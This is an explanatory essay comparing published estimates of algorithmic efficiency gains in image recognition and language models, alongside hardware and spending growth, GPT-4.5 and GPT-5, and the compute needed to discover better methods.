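*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares how many operations it took to train AlexNet and newer networks to the same accuracy. Each network had to include the right answer in its top five guesses for 79.1% of the ImageNet test photographs, as AlexNet did. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much computation per pass. Efficiency doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law would have made the same training only 11 times cheaper over that period.

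The 44-fold gain depends on some small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have cut the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also reduced the newer networks' weight adjustments more smoothly than usual during training, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold but made little difference to final accuracy.

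The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends even more on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the rate could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. With extra compute, an old network, like an old chess program, soon reaches an easy target but may never reach a hard one.

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore avoided choosing a single target. Using a collection of 124 image-recognition networks, they fitted a formula with terms for compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. They attributed any improvement associated with the year to algorithms. By this estimate, better algorithms halved the compute required every nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. That range is equivalent to an eightfold to 1.4-fold improvement each year.

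One study used Shapley values to divide the credit for improvements in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. Between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a network from 2016, algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement and compute for 29%. Between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a much larger and later network, algorithms and compute each accounted for 44% and additional training images for the other 12%.

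### Language models

Ho and colleagues used a similar method on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better, on three standard collections of text. Their formula was

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To represent better methods, they let both N and D count for more each year, as if the network and its training text had grown. They tested about 90 versions of the formula by checking how well each predicted models left out of the fit.

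"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Based on Shapley values, it attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more training text, and 5% to 40% to better algorithms.

The factor of 22,000 comes from extending this rate over nine years. Ho and colleagues found no saving as large as 10,000-fold in their data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho later conceded that the formula treated all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date, which is clearly false. He cited Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

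Most tests of language models are useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a single capability number and each test a difficulty number, then adjusted these numbers to predict the scores as well as possible.

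To turn capability into compute, they looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods at different scales, so the differences in capability should come from compute. Averaged over the families, capability rose by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.72). Among the best models of each period, better methods added 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore

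e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

This separates compute from methods better than looking for both in the same historical trend, but each family has only four models. The third family alone would give a gain of about 20 a year instead of 6, and the full range across families is from no gain to 50.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the individual inventions behind the factor of 22,000. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The transformer design and the tested features together gave a gain of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for better training text and other changes they had not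 tested, the total gain stayed below 100.

They then compared the transformer at several sizes with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a summary forward. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one that took more compute. Extending the two trends to 2023 levels of compute gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency. Researchers had also found in 2022 that networks were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and correcting this added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. The total gain from all changes was 3,360-fold, and these two accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

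Alpha-beta pruning behaves in the same way, since it saves more the deeper a program searches.

Suppose a laboratory switches from the LSTM to the transformer while its models are small, and cuts the compute it needs by a factor of 7.9. It later buys more machines and aims for the harder target, where the saving is a factor of 29. This further 3.7-fold increase depends on both the transformer and the extra compute. Nothing new was invented between the two steps, but a laboratory that bought the same machines and kept the LSTM would have saved nothing. Any division of the credit between algorithms and compute is therefore a convention.

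The apparent rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. For someone limited to 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods might be worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would provide.

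The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute at which the figure applies. Epoch AI's account of the same study gives a total gain of over 20,000 at 10^23 operations, so the total is very sensitive to the details. The LSTM might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning it as they have the transformer. The direct measurements, 7.9 and 29, are much more reliable.

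It is also unclear why the gains favour large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If their compute had been fixed, they might have found better methods for small runs, as some university laboratories do now. Christiano had asked much the same question about chess programs.

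### Better training text

All these estimates include better training text in algorithmic progress, because it improves results for the same compute. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better text accounts for most of the measured gain.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, the newest text was worth a factor of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe was worth 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, text accounts for about two-thirds of the progress.

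Patel and Han describe the gains from the newest text and the newest recipe as mostly independent. If they were, the two together should give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. But the combined rate they report, a factor of 1.57 a year, compounds to only about 15 times over six years, so the gains seem to overlap substantially.

They also warn against concluding that the training recipes hardly mattered. Many of the changes keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that tests on small models can't show. Careful selection of text may matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

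Some better training data comes from other models, as in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capability and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used for BERT, which had to be trained first.

### Matching old models and building better ones

The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Grace's study. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several scores on a combined index of ten tests, the author fitted a line through the models that had each reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold a year,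 and a weighted average gave 57-fold.

The full version on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, shows how much the lines differ. One falls twofold a year, while another, based on less than seven months of releases, falls 30,000-fold a year. A commenter objected that the high figures came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which made later models look good by comparison. The author removed both, which left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

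Other objections are stronger. Developers may have tuned later models to the tests, and many later models do extra computation while answering, which the training figures don't include. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Matching an old model is easier than building a better one, partly because the old model can supply training data. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a broad knowledge test fell 50-fold. The best model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved only 7.5-fold. Compute explained 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end.

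The last figure is for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It got less out of its compute than OpenAI's other models tended to, and a more efficient model in its place would probably have lowered compute's share.

The table converts the estimates to yearly rates. A rate of 3 means that reaching the same performance takes a third as much compute a year later.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range given |
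|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Large models, 2012 to 2023, extrapolated | 2.1 | None for the rate |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by all developers, 2023 to 2024 | About 3.5 | None for the rate |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 tests combined | 6 | 1 to 50 |
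| MIRI | Matching existing models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, for the next year |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Patel and Han's low figure applies to models too small to benefit from gains that grow with scale, while MIRI's high figure includes gains from distillation and from training after the initial stage of predicting text. The estimates also aren't fully independent, because Neil Thompson, who led the 2022 study of computing power in chess and other fields, is an author of three of them, and Ho is the first author of two.

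*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes closer agreement among three sources: the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of a factor of about 4 a year, and a figure of about 3 based on falling prices. But the third figure measures the cost of using models rather than training them, so it could agree with the others by coincidence.

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI article was that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, and he added that his guess might change from one day to the next. He found the tenfold rate hard to reconcile with the models, because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale help explain the gap, but he isn't sure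 they are enough.

### Faster chips and larger budgets

Larger budgets accounted for only about a fifth of the doublings in speed between the Ferranti Mark 1 and the Cray-1, but spending has since become the larger factor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, and that spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Over ten years, these rates multiply compute per dollar by about 58 and spending by about 9,500, so spending accounts for 69% of the doublings in compute.

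The compute used in the largest training runs grew even faster, at about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If compute per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, hardware progress accounted for a quarter of the doublings in training compute. The rest must have come from changes such as buying more chips, running them for longer or giving one model a larger share of them.

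Even 1.5-fold a year may be too high an estimate of hardware progress in recent years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of the cost of using openly available models to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Better hardware made this about 1.3 times cheaper each year, while better algorithms made it 3.2 times cheaper (90% range 1.5 to 6.8). At 1.3-fold a year, hardware progress would explain only a sixth of the growth in the largest training runs.

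Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* relied on computing becoming cheaper, but most of the recent growth in computing depended on companies' willingness to spend more. That willingness has limits that chip-making does not. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year for another decade, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $9.5 trillion.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 looked like a test of how far larger training runs could still improve language models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the model disappointing and took it as evidence that scaling had stopped working. OpenAI released GPT-5 six months later, and Epoch AI estimated that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

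GPT-5 nevertheless performed much better than GPT-4.5, scoring 2.65 at its high setting against 2.09 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 tests. If scores rose with compute at the average rate they estimated for the Llama families, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times as much compute to close that gap through compute alone.

Compute still mattered, but some of it had moved from pretraining to later training and to answering questions. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take nearly all the compute. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train such models further after pretraining, often by trial and error on problems whose answers can be checked. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute. However,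 each answer then takes considerably more compute, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

It also leaves out the compute that went into other models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a reasoning model released before GPT-5, from GPT-4.5. A commenter on MIRI's study repeated a stronger prediction, that OpenAI could not have made GPT-5 without GPT-4.5. These are guesses by outsiders, but if either is right, some of the compute spent on the disappointing GPT-4.5 contributed to its successors.

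Published estimates of the compute used to train a model also normally leave out experiments. Before a large training run, researchers train many smaller models to choose the design, the training text and the settings. A company could therefore use less compute to train a new model than it used for its last one, while using more compute overall.

### Does finding better algorithms need compute?

Stockfish's developers needed millions of test games to find small improvements, and neural network researchers also need a lot of compute to tell which ideas work. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues note that other methods may make small models worse and large ones better, so a researcher with a small computer would discard them. Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably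 have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it.

Even checking which past improvements worked takes a lot of compute. At one of their five scales, Patel and Han trained 49 combinations of recipe and text with 3.16 × 10^18 operations each. Together these runs took about 1.5 × 10^20 operations, enough to train AlexNet 330 times, yet Patel and Han called their experiment extremely small. According to Ho, a shortage of compute is also why Gundlach and colleagues used such small networks.

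A forum commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* claims that most of the clever ideas would not have happened if the price of compute had never fallen, because researchers find them by trial and error and leave the failures out of their papers. Whittington made the same argument about chess programs, and neither of them offers measurements.

There is less evidence on the other side. Ho observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he attributes the improvement mainly to better data. Patel and Han cite a remark by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training on different text and comparing the results. Each trial might be small, but there would be a great many of them.

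Researchers could learn more about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute by giving comparable teams different amounts for experiments and measuring how much more slowly the teams with less improve their methods. Ho lists the effect of compute shortages as one of the open questions.
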